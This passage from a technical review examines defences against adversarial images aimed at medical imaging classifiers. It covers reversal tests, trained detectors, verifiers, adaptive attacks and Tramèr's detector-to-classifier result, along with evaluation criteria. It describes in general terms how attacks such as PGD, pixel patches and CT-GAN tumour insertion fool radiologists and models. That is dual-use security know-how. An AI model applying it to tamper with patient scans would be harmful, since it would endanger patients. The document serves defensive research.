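The test can miss an adversarial patch. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224-by-224 scan. If it gives the wrong class a large lead, changing five pixels will rarely reverse the classification, so the test will usually return "not flipped". A radiologist who opens the scan will usually notice a patch of this size.

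*CT-GAN* (2019) describes a pair of image generators that add lung cancer to three-dimensional CT scans or remove it. Three radiologists read a mix of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of patients when a tumour had been added to the scan, and called 94% healthy when one had been removed. A lung cancer screening model gave the wrong diagnosis for every altered scan.

Some attacks change what a scan shows, and the classifier's answer matches the altered scan. The reversal test will probably give the same result as it would for a genuine scan showing the same thing, because the altered scan need not be any closer to a decision boundary.

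The hospital therefore has to check where the file came from. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2024) propose hardening the hospital's systems and using digital signatures. The scanner signs an image with a secret key, and the hospital can verify the signature without knowing that key. An attacker who can replace both an image and its stored hash defeats an ordinary hash check, but can't sign the new image. A signature doesn't protect against changes made before signing, such as a patch on the lens. In *The Integrity of Medical AI*, Mirsky argues that conventional security measures like these are a better answer than algorithmic defences to both adversarial images and medical deepfakes.

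### Flips that the search overlooks

Whether a search finds a flip depends heavily on how well the search suits the network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that random search beat a leading gradient-based attack on networks trained to resist that attack. On an ImageNet transformer with a budget of 50 pixels, the gradient attack did better, leaving 30.5% of images correctly classified, compared with 40.3% for random search. In the same paper, two other attacks left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as a combination of the strongest attacks did.

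When the search fails to find a flip that exists, the test returns "not flipped". A second search of a different type would help find these flips, but it would also find more flips on clean scans, so the operator would have to set the threshold again.

A verifier searches for a proof that no flip exists. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates a linear function that is guaranteed to stay below the margin for every allowed image. Its lowest value is easy to find by adding up the $k$ largest pixel effects, as in the two-class example. If that value is above zero, no set of $k$ pixels can flip the image. Otherwise, the program divides the possible pixel sets into smaller groups, calculates a tighter bound for each, and solves the remaining cases exactly.

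One program had up to 30 minutes per image on most networks to prove that changing a given number of pixels couldn't flip the classification. Excluding images with a known flip, it succeeded in 99.8% of cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six. Nearly all of these were 28-by-28 greyscale images on small networks. A 224-by-224 scan has about a billion times as many possible sets of five pixels, so a hospital can't expect such proofs for its own classifier soon. A proof also wouldn't show that the scan is clean, since an attack that pushes far into the wrong class can produce an image that no five-pixel change will flip.

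### Trained detectors and the size of the change

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested detectors that learn from examples of attacked scans. Their three VGG16 classifiers were trained to detect cancer in lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two of the five detectors were neural networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, that took the image itself as input. The other three were simpler statistical models that used features extracted by a DenseNet.

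All five were trained on clean images and images attacked with BIM. The next table gives their accuracy on equal numbers of clean and BIM images, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives the accuracy when the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.004, about one grey level, and then by at most 0.008.

| Detector | Lung CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2%, 99.3% | 100%, 100% | 85.8%, 88.4% |
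| DenseNet | 98.4%, 99.1% | 98.7%, 100% | 75.8%, 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6%, 92.3% | 69.8%, 83.0% | 87.0%, 95.3% |
| Random forest | 81.2%, 89.1% | 61.7%, 75.9% | 70.9%, 97.9% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9%, 91.4% | 68.7%, 80.6% | 81.3%, 84.1% |

Smaller perturbations were harder to detect, and this was also true of FGSM and PGD attacks. Many earlier studies of medical detectors had tested only one perturbation size, which hid this weakness. Training on smaller perturbations helped until the differences became too faint for the detectors to learn.

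Very small perturbations also do less damage, which Joel and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But even with the 0.004 limit, PGD cut accuracy on brain MRI from 92.4% to 7.65%, and at that limit the DenseNet detector was right about only 80.5% of images.

The detection scores also include some harmless attacks. On all three types of scan, accuracy under PGD was almost the same as the original error rate. On CT, for example, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time before the attack and 25.6% after it. This suggests that the attack reversed nearly every prediction, correcting those that had been wrong.

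The reversal test may work best on the attacks that trained detectors are most likely to miss. Trained detectors rely on the trace an attack leaves in the image, which grows with the perturbation. An attack barely large enough to change the class leaves little trace, but it also gives the wrong class such a small lead that changing a few pixels can reverse the classification. A larger attack is harder to reverse, but its trace is easier to detect.

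Both checks could still miss the same image. On a very sensitive network, changing each pixel by one grey level can be enough to give the wrong class a large lead, as in the dense example above. The trained detector might miss such an attack because the changes are too small, and the reversal test might miss it because changing a few pixels doesn't overcome the lead.

Nobody seems to have tested a few-pixel reversal test together with a trained detector on medical images. In the closest experiment, which used handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues combined their iteration count with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal images and flags those it reproduces badly. The iteration count caught every attack up to $\kappa = 15$ and missed about 3% at $\kappa = 20$. The autoencoder missed 21% at $\kappa = 0$ and none at $\kappa = 20$, and the two together caught every attack.

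Joel and colleagues tested their ResNet detector with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images so that it learns to resist attacks. The table shows accuracy on clean and attacked scans together. Clean scans that the detector wrongly removed count as errors.

| Defence | Lung CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
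| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Using both was best only on CT. On brain MRI, adding the detector to the adversarially trained classifier cost almost 8 percentage points.

### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker who knows about a reversal test will try to produce an image that the model classifies with ordinary confidence and whose classification is no easier to reverse than a clean scan's. This usually requires a larger change to the image, so the test can make an attack harder without preventing it.

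Defences have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* claimed unprecedented accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of its detector, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that such an attacker later defeated the detector. In medical imaging, Levy and colleagues found that an informed attacker could evade all five advanced defences they examined.

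The best evidence for the defence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested it against an informed attacker in their digit experiment and again on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 test used an adversarially trained network and allowed changes with an L2 size of up to 1.6. The detector caught every attack at $\kappa = 0$, and from $\kappa = 15$ on, the attacker could no longer change the class within the size limit. With the detector and adversarial training combined, no more than 3% of attacks got through at any setting.

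These tests used no medical images and covered only one way of evading the detector, raising $\kappa$. Zhao and colleagues considered a more direct attack on the iteration count, but dismissed it as computationally infeasible without trying it. Their detector counts the iterations of a dense second attack, so the results may not hold for a count of changed pixels.

The perfect score on digits is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack that Zhao and colleagues tried was far from the strongest possible. The test allowed changes with an L2 size of up to 8.4. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that a limit of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within 8.4, an attacker could probably replace many of the digits with a clean picture of a different digit,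 which the detectors would have little reason to flag.

Combining defences doesn't remove the need for such tests. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three combined defences, two of which had components designed to work together. An informed attacker defeated all three with small changes.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's main result is that a detector robust at distance $d$ can be turned into a classifier robust at distance $d/2$. A detector is robust at distance $d$ on a scan if it accepts the clean version and classifies it correctly, and either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance. Researchers can use this result to judge claims about a detector before anyone has broken it.

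A detector that is robust against changes to 10 pixels can be turned into a classifier that is robust against changes to 5. If an attacker changes 5 pixels of an X-ray that shows pneumonia and the detector accepts the altered X-ray, the detector must classify it as pneumonia, because the change is within the 10-pixel limit. If the detector flags the altered X-ray, the classifier searches for an accepted image that differs from it by at most 5 pixels, and returns the detector's label for that image. At least one such image exists, because the clean X-ray qualifies. Any image the search finds is at most 5 + 5 = 10 pixels away from the clean X-ray, so the detector must classify it as pneumonia too.

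The classifier is too slow to be practical, because it may have to search every five-pixel variant of the scan. Tramèr compares the procedure to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect 10 errors can correct 5.

The result also holds in reverse, and the detector Tramèr constructs to show this is a complete reversal test. Suppose the classifier labels a scan correctly whichever 5 pixels change, and an attacker changes the label by altering 10 pixels. Restoring 5 of those 10 leaves an image only 5 pixels from the clean scan, which the classifier labels correctly, so 5 changes are enough to flip the attacked scan. On such scans, a complete test with a budget of 5 therefore catches every successful attack of up to 10 pixels. The argument about undoing a sparse attack guaranteed detection only up to 5 pixels.

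The price is again a false alarm on every clean scan that 5 pixels can flip.

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks with an L2 size of 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke several of them.

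The same check applies to the noise test for radiology, whose paper claims that nobody could craft an adaptive attack against it. Tramèr's estimate subtracts the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. With the noise test's averages and its least accurate classifier, that leaves 100 − 3.0 − 5.2 − 11 = about 81%. If this held for every attack up to the largest limit tested, 0.01, it would imply a classifier with 81% accuracy under any attack up to half that limit, 0.005. The brain MRI classifier of Joel and colleagues had less than 8% accuracy at 0.004. The claim that no adaptive attack exists therefore implies a breakthrough in robust classification, and needs evidence as strong as such a breakthrough would.

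The result doesn't rule out useful detectors. A detector may work well against attackers who don't know about it, and a claim limited to such attackers implies nothing about robust classification. Very slow classifiers might also be more robust than fast ones, although Tramèr sees more evidence that robustness is limited by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power. The proof also doesn't cover patches when distance is measured by patch size, because it needs two small changes to add up to one of limited size, and two patches in opposite corners don't form one larger patch.

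### What a convincing evaluation would report

A study of a few-pixel reversal test on medical images would need to include the following:

- False alarm rates for borderline, blurred and misclassified scans, listed separately from clear ones.
- The number of attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. If 700 of 1,000 attacks change it and the detector catches 630 of those, the detection rate is 90% and the attacker succeeds in 7% of attempts. Readers need both figures.
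- Detection rates for sparse and dense attacks at several final confidence levels, including attacks that continue well past the boundary.
- The search method, pixel budget and number of queries, with results from a second type of search on the same images.
- The detection rate of the low-confidence flag alone at the same false alarm rate. Without it, readers can't tell whether the pixel search adds anything.
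- The share of scans on which the detector accepts and correctly classifies the clean image and also withstands every attack tried. Tramèr asks for this figure because it allows a direct comparison with robust classifiers, which an AUC alone does not.
- Attacks designed specifically against the test, preferably by people who didn't build it. All thirteen defences that failed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already undergone adaptive tests by their own designers, and the paper concludes that such attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.
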